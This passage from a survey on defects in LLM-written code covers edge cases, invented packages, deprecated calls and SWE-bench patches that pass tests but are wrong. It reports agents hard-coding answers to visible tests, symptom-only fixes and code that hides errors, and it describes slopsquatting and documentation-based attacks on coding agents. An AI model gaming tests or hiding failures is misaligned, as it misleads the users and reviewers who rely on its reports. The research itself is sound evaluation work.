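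Such gaps also occur in unaltered prompts. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote and reviewed the prompts themselves, and classified 29 of its 113 tasks as underspecified. Each had at least one requirement that the prompt did not state and that most models with passing solutions skipped. In two tasks studied closely, an additional test passed on the reference solution but failed on every model's solution. Each prompt had two coherent readings, and the models followed a different one from the reference solution, so the failures did not reveal a defect in the models' code.

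Careful screening does not remove every such gap. OpenAI had 93 professional developers check SWE-bench Verified (*UTBoost*, 2025), yet some of the benchmark's tests are still stricter than the issue reports.

A correct solution does not prove that the prompt was adequate. Tambon and colleagues found that even for the CoderEval task whose docstring misdescribes what the tests require, each of the three models produced at least one program that passed all the tests. A model can guess the intended behaviour correctly or, if the code is public, reproduce it from its training data.

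In other cases the generated code violates a requirement that the prompt did state. One problem that Fang and colleagues made incomplete is to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given word. They deleted the worked example, in which ABC becomes ABCBA, but kept the instruction to find the shortest palindrome. The model's code appended the whole word in reverse, which turns ABC into ABCCBA. Fang and colleagues attribute the failure to the missing example. The example might have prevented it, but the code is still defective because it violates a stated requirement.

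When the prompt really is incomplete, the usual reply to the objection is that a human programmer would ask for clarification more often. Wu and Fard start by observing that leading software engineers ask clarifying questions, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues likewise write that developers seek missing context through dialogue. Neither study gave programmers the altered prompts, so the difference between people and models remains unmeasured.

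The reply is more convincing for some gaps than for others. Vijayvargiya and colleagues define an underspecified task as one that lacks information an expert would need to solve it. An expert who noticed the gap would have good reason to ask, and an agent that submits a change without asking has made an avoidable mistake, even if the issue report is also flawed. The docstring about duplicates is a weaker case, because a programmer might settle on one reading without noticing the other. With the product of digits, asking would be unusual, and whoever left out the word "odd" is at fault.

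## Missed edge cases and missing checks

Code with a missed edge case returns the right result for most inputs but the wrong one for an unusual, permitted input, such as an empty list or a zero. A model can make this mistake even when it reads the specification correctly.

In Python, a natural way to return the last `n` items of a list is `items[-n:]`, which counts `n` places back from the end and returns everything from there on. For the list `[4, 7, 9]` and `n = 2`, it returns `[7, 9]`. For `n = 0`, it should return an empty list, but minus zero is zero, so Python starts at the beginning and returns all three items without raising an error.

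A single test with n = 0 exposes this defect, but random tests can easily miss it. If a test draws n uniformly from the integers 0 to 9, it has a one in ten chance of drawing zero. Five independent tests all miss the defect with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and it takes 29 tests to bring that below 5%.

An obvious repair, `items[len(items)-n:]`, handles zero correctly but can fail when n is larger than the list. If n is 5 and the list has three items, the starting position is −2 and the function returns the last two items instead of all three. Keeping the original line and treating zero separately avoids both problems.

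### Missing checks and hidden errors

If a caller passes n = −1 to the original function, Python evaluates `items[1:]` and returns everything except the first item. A negative count makes no sense, but the function does not reject it. A check is missing when code does not guard against invalid input or a failed call, such as a failed attempt to save a record. Whether this is a defect depends on the specification, because the calling code may already guarantee a valid value. If the input comes from untrusted users, a missing check can also let an attacker inject commands.

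Code can also have too many guards. A guard against a situation that cannot occur mainly adds code to read, but a guard that hides errors does more damage. If an earlier step failed to load the list and left `items` as `None`, Python's empty value, `items[-n:]` crashes and the problem is visible. With a try/except block that catches every error and returns an empty list, the calling code cannot distinguish a failed load from a list that is actually empty.

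### Stronger tests for HumanEval

ChatGPT's faulty sorting function passed HumanEval's original tests because there were few of them and they used simple inputs. To find such defects, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark. For each task, ChatGPT reads a correct solution and writes about 30 inputs intended to be difficult. A program then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce about 1,000 more. EvalPlus runs the correct solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs.

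The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original HumanEval (7.3 without four tasks that have more than 100 each). In 2023, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the extended ones, so 20 of the 145 solutions that passed the original tests were wrong. ChatGPT's rate fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Across 26 models, the largest relative drop was 28.9%, for pass@100.

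*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) examined 21 HumanEval solutions that failed HumanEval+, and some of the failures were not missed edge cases. Sixteen had trouble with boundary values such as zero, with particular input structures, or with speed. The other five had specifications too ambiguous to classify.

HumanEval+ reveals little about missing checks. Liu and colleagues wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 tasks, and the test generator discards any input that violates them. If a task's conditions rule out negative numbers, a function that mishandles them can still pass.

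People also make these mistakes. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's human-written reference solutions, and five of those solutions mishandled edge cases such as an empty list. Another, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejects the 31st of every month. Its rule for 30-day months lacks a pair of parentheses, so the limit of 30 applies to all months. None of the original tests exposed this error.

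Newer models do much better on the stronger tests. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models five attempts at each HumanEval+ task. A Claude Sonnet model passed the tests on 92.80% of its attempts. GPT-5.4 solved 159 of the 164 tasks at least once but only 145 on all five attempts. It could write a correct program for the other 14 but did not do so every time, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain those failures.

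When Li and colleagues gave the Claude model a Python interpreter and told it to test its solution, it succeeded in 11 more of 820 attempts, raising its score to 94.15%. The gain may have been small because running the code exposes a missed edge case only if the model tries an input that triggers it.

These scores may overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar edge cases. The tests have been public since 2023, and according to the EvalPlus leaderboard, training on similar data can affect results.

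### How the language hides a defect

In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on contest-style problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, and read about 30 failing programs for each kind of failure. The sample is too small to give reliable frequencies, but the examples show how edge cases become visible or stay hidden in different languages.

One Rust program searches for the largest divisor d of a number p for which dⁿ is no greater than p, counting down from d = p. Suppose p is 4,294,967,296 (2³²) and n is 2. The first value of dⁿ is then 2⁶⁴, which is too large for a 64-bit integer, so in Rust's debug mode the program stops with an overflow error. In Java, the same multiplication wraps around to 0. Since 0 is less than p, the program would accept 4,294,967,296 and print it without any warning, although the correct answer is 65,536. Only a test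 with a large enough input would reveal the error. Python avoids the problem because its integers grow as needed.

Another Rust program creates a table with n rows and n columns, numbered 0 to n − 1, but a loop writes to column n in the last row. Rust checks every index and stops the program. C does not, so an equivalent C program might overwrite neighbouring memory and continue. This off-by-one error is a boundary mistake, but ordinary inputs trigger it. The loop runs when n is at least 3, so the program crashes on all but the smallest inputs.

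In a third case, a C++ program creates an array with N(N − 1)/2 entries. For N = 1,000 that is only 499,500 entries, but one test used N = 100,000, which requires about 5 billion, and the program crashed. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the crash to a failed attempt to reserve that much memory. However, the program stores N as an `int`, which usually has 32 bits, and the product N(N − 1) is too large for that type. On a typical system it would silently wrap around and give an array of about 705 million entries. This overflow may therefore have caused the crash by making the array too small, so that the program later used a position beyond its end.

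The fourth example produces a wrong answer without crashing. The task is to decide whether √a + √b < √c, and the model's C program computes the three square roots and compares them. This works for most inputs but not when the two sides are large and nearly equal. For a = 249,999,999, b = 250,000,000 and c = 999,999,998, the left side is smaller by about 0.000000000000016. Neighbouring double-precision numbers of this size are more than 200 times as far apart, so rounding decides the result.

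Whole numbers avoid the rounding. Squaring both sides shows that the inequality holds exactly when c − a − b is positive and

4ab < (c − a − b)²

For these values, the left side is 249,999,999,000,000,000 and the right side is 1 larger, so the correct answer is yes. A programmer has to know about the limits of floating-point arithmetic to see that the simpler version is defective.

PROBE's tests probably miss some defects of this kind. When the researchers had a language model write additional test inputs, they kept only those for which all the human-written reference solutions they ran gave the same output. This protects against wrong expected results, but it also removes any input on which just one of those solutions fails, and such inputs probably include difficult edge cases.

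### Exception handling in agent-written code

An exception is an error that interrupts a program unless some part of the code catches it. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives an invented example of code that hides one. A function tries to save some data and returns the status "ok". If the save raises an exception, the function logs a warning and still returns "ok". It also doesn't check the result of the save, so it would return "ok" even if the save returned a failure value instead of raising an exception.

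Parris used a static analysis tool to compare 955 files attributed to AI coding agents with 955 files attributed to people, matched by programming language and size. The tool flagged 263 suppressed exceptions in the agents' files and 185 in the human files, a ratio of 1.42. An earlier comparison of 300 files from each group found 61 and 43, almost the same ratio. However, the tool flagged more unsupervised background tasks in the human files (96 versus 80), and several other error-handling checks had similar counts for both groups.

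This is limited evidence that agents hide errors more often. Parris designed the tool to look for the pattern he expected, and its findings are not confirmed defects, since continuing after an error is sometimes intentional. The tool also cannot determine who wrote a flagged line. A few files can greatly affect the totals. In the earlier comparison, one human-written file produced 22 of the 32 most serious findings for TypeScript. The matching did not account for what the software does, and a web service may need more exception handling than a mathematical library.

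Parris proposes that training on human feedback causes the pattern. A crash is obvious to a person rating the output, but a program that catches the error and returns something can look successful, so training could favour code that hides errors. He did not test this, but suggests comparing a model's code for the same tasks before and after such training.

Automatic tests could create a similar incentive if they never make a call fail. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of the code the tests ran in 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from five coding agents. Error-handling code, such as try and catch blocks, was the most consistently under-tested, with tests missing up to 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. A handler that wrongly reports success will pass if no test triggers it. Error handling written by people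 may be just as poorly tested, so these percentages do not establish a difference between agents and people.

### Possible causes of missed edge cases

One proposed cause is that training code mostly handles ordinary inputs. This is plausible, and the defects in HumanEval's reference solutions show that even carefully prepared human code omits edge cases. Training the same model on data with more or fewer examples of edge-case handling would test this directly. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Nogueira and colleagues did this, since both studied models that were already trained.

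Another proposed cause is that the tests used to reward models in training also favour ordinary inputs and seldom try cases such as n = 0. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) provides related evidence from tests that models wrote for existing functions. Those tests included about 93% of the true/false boundary values that the functions should handle, but only 38.8% of the empty inputs, 34.8% of the null values (which stand for missing data) and 23.8% of the negative numbers. Coverage was high when the source code showed which value to try and low when it did not.

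This matters for agents that write both the code and its tests. A model can read a special case for zero in the code and write a matching test, but if the special case is missing, nothing in the code points to it. Code coverage does not reveal the omission either, because any test of `items[-n:]` runs the whole line. The agent can therefore overlook zero in both the code and the tests and still have every test pass. The study measured what models test but did not examine whether training on such tests causes defects in the code they write.

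A third suggestion is that models leave out checks because they prefer short programs. Nogueira and colleagues found that generated solutions were shorter than human ones in every language except Python, but they compared only solutions that had passed the tests, so their result is not evidence that the shorter programs lacked necessary checks. A preference for brevity would also not explain the additional exception handlers that Parris reports, because every handler adds lines. Researchers could test the idea by asking models for the same function at several lengths and counting the edge cases each version misses.

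## Invented functions, packages and parameters

An invented API is a function, parameter, attribute or package that generated code uses but that does not exist. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions, parameters and attributes that a library, a collection of ready-made code, offers to other programs. Developers usually download a library as a package from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Most researchers call invented APIs "hallucinated", as Tambon and colleagues did for the objects behind 9.57% of their labels.

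### From an immediate error to no error

Suppose a Python program needs to remove "https://" from the start of a web address. In Python 3.9 and later, `address.removeprefix("https://")` does this. A model can get this step wrong in several ways, listed here from the error that becomes apparent soonest to the one that may never become apparent.

| Defect | Example | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The package does not exist | An import of a package nobody has published | During installation or the build, or when the program starts |
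| A real library lacks the function | `address.remove_prefix("https://")` | During compilation in Java or Rust, but in Python only when the line runs |
| The function lacks the parameter | `address.removeprefix("https://", ignore_case=True)` | Usually at the same point, although some functions silently ignore unknown options |
| The call is valid only in another version | `address.removeprefix("https://")` in Python 3.8 | When someone uses the code with the wrong version |
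| A real function does not behave as the model assumed | `address.lstrip("https://")` | Possibly never |

The last example runs in every version, but `lstrip` treats its argument as a set of characters and strips the start of the text until it reaches a character outside that set. It correctly turns "https://example.org" into "example.org", because "e" is not in the set, but it turns "https://test.org" into "est.org", because "t" is. Here the model has invented only the function's behaviour, and compilers don't check whether a function does what the programmer wanted.

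The same thing can happen with a whole package. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a request for a Python tool that extracts tables from PDF files. A model may recommend installing `tabula` instead of the correct package, `tabula-py`. `tabula` exists, but it only formats plain-text tables and was last released in 2012. The installation succeeds, so the mistake appears only when the code calls something that `tabula` lacks.

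### How models arrive at the names

The sampling loop does not check whether a name exists. Libraries follow naming conventions, so each token of an invented name can be likely even if the full name does not exist.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gives an example from OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for recording what a running program does. Claude Haiku 4.5 imported three of its packages:

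- `@opentelemetry/sdk-metrics`
- `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`
- `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`

The first and third exist. The second is invented, but it follows the pattern of the third: "exporter", then the kind of data, then where or how to send it. Small models make similar mistakes in Go, where a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?*, a 2025 study of package names in shell commands, found that models tended to give a real hosting site followed by a path that does not exist. It counted more than half of the generated github.com addresses as invented.

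In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) restricted four models to their most likely tokens, and the rate of invented names rose slightly. The restriction should have removed many of these names if they were just unlucky draws from the sampling procedure, so for many prompts the invented name is probably the model's most likely answer. Very random sampling does increase the rate, and at the most random settings the open models produced more invented names than real ones.

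Spracklen and colleagues also examined where the invented names come from. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character changes of a real one, so misspellings explain few of them. Packages that no longer exist accounted for 0.17%. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model recommended for Python.

Models are likely to guess a name from the naming pattern when they have seen the real name only a few times, as with rare or new libraries. In the same study, questions about recently popular topics led to invented names about 10% more often than older questions did. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, since newer topics may also be harder.

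### Rates for invented packages

Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on questions from Stack Overflow and on programming tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. Fourteen models answered in both Python and JavaScript and two only in Python, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

Code does not always show which packages it needs, because the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. The researchers therefore collected names from installation commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, and asked each model twice which packages were necessary, once showing it the code and once the original prompt. They compared the answers with lists of every package on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

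Of 2.23 million package names generated by the models, 19.7% did not exist. The rate averaged 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the lowest rate among open models was 13.63%.

To measure repetition, the researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the rest. Different models seldom invented the same name, and 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output.

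Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the names twice against the live registries.

| Model | Python names invented | JavaScript names invented | All names invented | Responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
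| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini's figure in the last column is low partly because the model returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, does about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. Churilov concludes that their rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models two years earlier. That comparison is less exact than it appears, because Churilov took package names only from installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The newer models may also have been trained on the prompts, which have been public since January 2025.

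Small differences in counting can change these rates considerably. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import statements as inventions when the imported name differed from the package name, as with `import yaml` for the PyYAML package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that wrongly counting Python's own standard modules would raise the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Even 24.7% is about five times Churilov's figure. The eight include models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so the improvement in frontier models does not extend to every model in use.

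### Registering an invented name

Trying to install an invented package is normally harmless, because the registry just returns an error. But anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm under an unused name. If a model repeatedly recommends the same missing package, an attacker can find the name by asking the model ordinary programming questions, and then publish malicious code under it. The installation command then works and can run the attacker's code on the user's computer. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and no privileged access to the model. The attack is practical because the model repeats the name. If the name appeared only once, no other user would be led to install the package.

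Invented package names reach more people when several models produce them. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. Outsiders could not register four of these, because they belong to a part of npm that a single organisation controls.

Researchers have demonstrated the first steps with harmless packages. According to Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem*, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security published an empty package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the installation command into one project's documentation. Automated systems also download packages, so the download total doesn't show how many programmers were deceived.

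In a later case, a model wrote instructions for coding agents that referred to a nonexistent package, `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of the real packages `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) reports that the reference spread to 237 GitHub repositories, and that downloads began after a researcher registered the name to keep it from attackers.

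There is also some evidence of real attacks. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a campaign of malicious packages discovered in October 2025, as one of the first large campaigns in which researchers recognised the slopsquatting pattern. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers, in a demonstration, used the technique against popular AI assistants to run code remotely.

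Most invented package names remain unclaimed. Of the 2,282 that Churilov's models produced, 25 had owners about six months later, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The list of names shared by all five models had become public by accident, but attackers did not visibly rush to use it. About 1% of names gained an owner whether or not they were on the list, though the comparison was too small to detect a modest effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

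### What CodeHalu counts

Studies that report a "hallucination rate" for code often count much more than invented names. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, apply the word to any code that looks plausible but does not run as expected or meet its requirements. They ran programs from 17 models on the contest problems of APPS and sorted the failures into four types, each with two subtypes:

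- Mapping: operations on the wrong type of data, or access to a position or key that does not exist.
- Naming: undefined variables and missing attributes ("identity"), or modules that do not exist or do not load ("external source").
- Resource: programs that run out of memory or similar resources, or that exceed the limits of a calculation or loop.
- Logic: wrong results, or output that degenerates into repetition or nonsense.

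Only the naming category covers invented APIs, and even there an undefined variable may just mean that the model left out a line. Tian and colleagues built a benchmark of 699 tasks from problems on which these failures were common. GPT-4 had identity failures on 27.74% of the relevant samples but external-source failures on only 0.57%. Ten of the 17 models had no external-source failures, while Llama 2 had them on 71.13% of the relevant samples.

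These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers selected samples on which several models had already failed in the same way. Contest problems also need few outside libraries, so models have little opportunity to invent packages. The models date from 2024 or earlier. *CodeTD* (2026) attributes about 78% of incorrect programs from more recent models to logical errors, and it also calls every incorrect program a hallucination.

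### Calls from another version

Library developers rename functions, move them and change what they do. They usually deprecate an old function before removing it, meaning that it still works but they advise against using it. PyTorch, a machine learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021. Public code contains all three, and a model trained on it has no reliable indication of which one suits the user's installed version.

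*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models use deprecated library calls instead of their replacements. It used 145 pairs of deprecated and replacement calls from eight Python libraries, along with 9,022 real functions that use a deprecated call and 19,103 that use a replacement. Given each function up to that call, seven models wrote the next line. When a model used either call in the pair, it chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time. But the models used neither in more than three quarters of cases, so deprecated calls appeared in only about 3% to 8% of all completions.

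The models' choice depended heavily on the surrounding code. In functions originally written with the old call, the models chose it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% in functions written with the new one. Models therefore tend to keep using old calls when they extend an old project. This is sometimes right, because the project may depend on a version that lacks the new call. Programmers also leave many such calls unchanged. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of them.

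All seven models date from early 2024 or before, but later models also struggled when the prompt specified a version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites success rates of 48% to 51% for leading models on such tasks.

Generated code can run successfully and still contain deprecated calls. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored programs twice, first accepting only current calls and then also accepting deprecated ones that still work. The best of its adapted models solved 26.83% of tasks by the strict standard and nearly five percentage points more by the lenient one. Programs that pass only the lenient standard work now but may stop working after an upgrade.

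### Documentation, type checking and running the code

Looking up relevant packages and adding the results to the prompt can reduce how often a model invents packages. Spracklen and colleagues built a searchable collection of statements about which popular packages suit which questions, and added the five most relevant statements to each prompt. This reduced CodeLlama's rate of invented packages from 26.28% to 13.40% and DeepSeek Coder's from 16.14% to 12.24%. In the 2026 comparison of defences, a similar method lowered the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. Lookup roughly halved the rate at best in these experiments, perhaps because the search misses the right package or the model doesn't use the search results.

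Asking the models to check their own answers helped less. DeepSeek's rate of invented package names fell to 13.04%, while CodeLlama's hardly changed because it classified most names as valid. Further training on answers without invented names lowered DeepSeek's rate much more, to 2.66%, but also cut the model's pass rate on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 51.4% to 25.3%.

For version problems, the documentation has to match the installed version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* reports that retrieved documentation improved results by up to 13.5% on Rust functions that a model had not seen, but that a model may still follow its training when the documentation contradicts it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant with web search that still failed to find the right call for a mathematical function, which PyTorch offers only in newer versions.

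Documentation can itself point to a package that does not exist. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers registered an unclaimed package name from documentation that companies publish for AI agents. A large company's coding agent then contacted the researchers' server. The model had not invented the package name, but was exposed by looking up the documentation.

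A type checker compares each call with the functions and parameters that a library declares. It can report `remove_prefix` or `ignore_case` without running the program, if it has accurate information about the installed version. It would accept `lstrip`, because that call is valid. Neither Spracklen and colleagues nor Churilov tested a type checker, so their studies do not show how far one would lower the rate.

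Running the code also exposes missing names, but only on the lines that run and only for the installed version of the library. The benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) therefore runs programs under both an old and a new version. Finding an invented name is easier than producing a correct program. When Nogueira and colleagues gave models the compilation errors from their code, the errors often disappeared but the program was still wrong.

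Checking that a package name exists is becoming less useful. Schipper looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. A better check covers who published the package, when they published it, and whether it does what the code needs.

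### Do people invent names too?

People also misremember names, although some developers regard invented APIs as a defect that only models produce. A programmer who moves between C++ and Python could easily type C++'s `remove_prefix` in Python, where the method is `removeprefix`. Attackers were registering misspelled versions of popular packages long before language models wrote code.

Many editors list a library's real functions as a programmer types, and a compiler or a first run rejects most of the wrong names that remain. These mistakes disappear within seconds, so reviewers and researchers who study finished code never see them. A model that writes a completion without tools has none of these checks. A fair comparison between models and people would have people write the same programs without an editor, documentation or a compiler, but the package studies included no human group.

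Churilov suggests that models learn certain wrong names from tutorials in which people refer to a package informally, though he did not test this. The scale of repetition does seem particular to models. A model can give the same wrong name, in otherwise competent code, to everyone who asks a similar question, whereas a programmer's false memory affects one project.

### What remains when an agent runs its code

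A coding agent has a programmer's tools, so it should be able to remove most invented functions and parameters once it runs the lines that contain them. The remaining defects are mostly those in the lower half of the table, plus a few in code that the agent's tests never run. Churilov's study excluded agents, so its rates should not be applied to them.

A call to an invented function in a Python error handler can go unnoticed indefinitely, because Python looks up the name only when the handler runs, and Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests miss most error-handling code. Tests can also hide an invented function when they replace the library with a stand-in object, as programmers often do. Python's standard `Mock` object accepts almost any function name by default, so a test that uses it can pass even though the real library has no such function.

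Version mismatches go undetected when the agent's environment differs from the one where the program will run. Deprecated calls go undetected because they still work, at most with a warning. Misuse of a function such as `lstrip` goes undetected unless a test happens to use an address like "https://test.org", and an agent that misunderstands the function has no particular reason to choose one.

Running code that imports an invented package can make the problem worse. If the import fails, the usual next step is to install the missing package, and an agent with permission may try the invented name. If nobody has registered that name, the agent gets another error and can correct itself, but if somebody has, the installation succeeds and the package's code may run before any test does.

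## Code that passes the tests but is wrong

A plausible but wrong patch is a code change that passes the available tests but fails stronger ones or breaks behaviour the software has to keep. The word "plausible" comes from automated program repair, where researchers built tools that changed code until its tests passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, cite an early study of such tools in which people judged only 11 of 84 passing patches correct.

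Code generated by a language model can pass its tests and still be wrong in at least three ways. The logic may be wrong in a case that no test covers. A patch may remove the reported symptom but leave its cause in place. Or the model may write code to satisfy the tests instead of the specification, for example by hard-coding the expected answers.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) describes a logic error in a patch for Django, a Python web framework. Django's admin pages have a "Save as new" button, which stores a copy of a record. According to the issue report, the button should depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a patch that requires both permissions, so users who can add records but not change them still don't get the button. The patch passed the tests because none of them covered such a user.

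Agents sometimes write code only to pass the tests they can see. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks that include an operating system kernel, documents agents that stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. SWE-bench hides its tests from agents, so the wrong patches that researchers find there probably come mostly from faulty logic and fixes that address only a bug's symptoms.

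### A symptom fix, line by line

Wang and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that this code crashes:

```python
with sp.evaluate(False):
    sp.S('Point2D(Integer(1),Integer(2))')
```

The first line turns off automatic evaluation, and the second creates the point (1, 2). SymPy stops with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real. The message comes from this check, where `message` stands for its text:

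```python
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(message)
```

The function `im` returns the imaginary part of a number. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check does not raise an error. With evaluation off, SymPy returns `im(1)` as an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true. The check therefore rejects every numeric coordinate, real or imaginary.

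An agent called CodeStory put the check inside a new condition:

```python
if evaluate:
    if any(...):  # the same check as before
        raise ValueError(message)
```

The patch skips the check only when evaluation is off, which removes the reported crash and passes the benchmark's tests. But it also lets through coordinates that really are imaginary. For example, `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1, should raise the error but now creates an invalid point.

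SymPy's developers kept the check and replaced `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`. The new check raises the error only if SymPy can tell that the imaginary part is not zero, so it allows `(1, 2)` and rejects `(I, 1)`. Both patches are small and easy to read, but Wang and colleagues had to look up how SymPy defines `im` and `is_zero` to tell which was right.

### Agents' patches compared with developers' fixes

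The SymPy patch is one of 877 passing patches that Wang and colleagues collected from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in the original pull request. When the researchers ran each project's other tests as well, 7.8% of the patches failed.

Wang and colleagues then built a tool, PatchDiff, that gives GPT-4o-mini the agent's patch and the developers' official fix and prompts it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. They ran each test 20 times on both versions to exclude tests with random results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the patches (29.6%). They examined 77 of these by hand and sorted them by the change that caused the difference.

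| Type of difference | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behaviour, but in different ways | 46.8% | Both add a comma when writing out a tuple, but only the official fix adds it to an empty one |
| The agent changes something extra | 27.3% | The agent also adds handling for the input 0 |
| The patches have no change in common | 20.8% | The agent alters a class, while the developers alter the condition for reporting an error |
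| The agent leaves out a change | 5.2% | The agent prevents a warning in one function but not in a second one |

Agents added behaviour about five times as often as they left it out. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22 patches that the researchers judged certainly wrong. Eleven of the 22 broke existing behaviour, as the SymPy patch did, and six solved only part of the problem. Three made an unrelated change, and two contained plain errors. One of the last two patches tries to catch an exception type that the code never defines, and it passed because no test reached that line.

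Code can differ from the official fix without being defective, and the official fix can be the worse of the two. In the tuple example, the developers' code turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python, and the agent's code avoids this error.

Wang and colleagues judged four of the 77 patches correct and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue reports lacked enough detail. In one of the undecided cases, saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib caused a crash. The agent's patch discards the figure's canvas (its drawing surface) and leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, whereas the official fix keeps it available. The person who reported the issue asked only for the crash to stop.

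If only the certain cases are counted, an estimated 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. *SWE-Bench+* (2024), an older study, classified 12.5% of the passing patches from a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Verified as incorrect and another 9.8% as incomplete, for a total between these two figures.

### Tests built from deliberately wrong patches

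Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, the model reads the issue report, the official fix and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any that check incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

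In the second stage, the model writes wrong versions of the official fix that still pass the tests. For example, a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy should recognise the word "NO" in any mix of capital and small letters. A wrong version recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No", and a test with "No" exposes it. A majority of three model judgments decides whether each version is wrong. If a correct version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

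These tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

At least one patch failed the new tests on 251 of the 500 problems. Asking a model for more tests, without any of the refinements, was enough to expose wrong patches on 190 of these problems. Tracing the affected code raised this to 198, and the deliberately wrong versions added the other 53.

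A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. On 150 problems from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent solved only 45.89%, stronger tests lowered scores by 16.46 percentage points on average, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified.

Two of the researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found logic errors in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Another 14 had wrong types, missed boundary cases or off-by-one errors, and four had other errors. The list has no category for a correct patch that a faulty test rejected, so it cannot show how often that happened.

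### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

Maintainers do not merge a change just because it passes tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches from five models as they would real contributions. Of the patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

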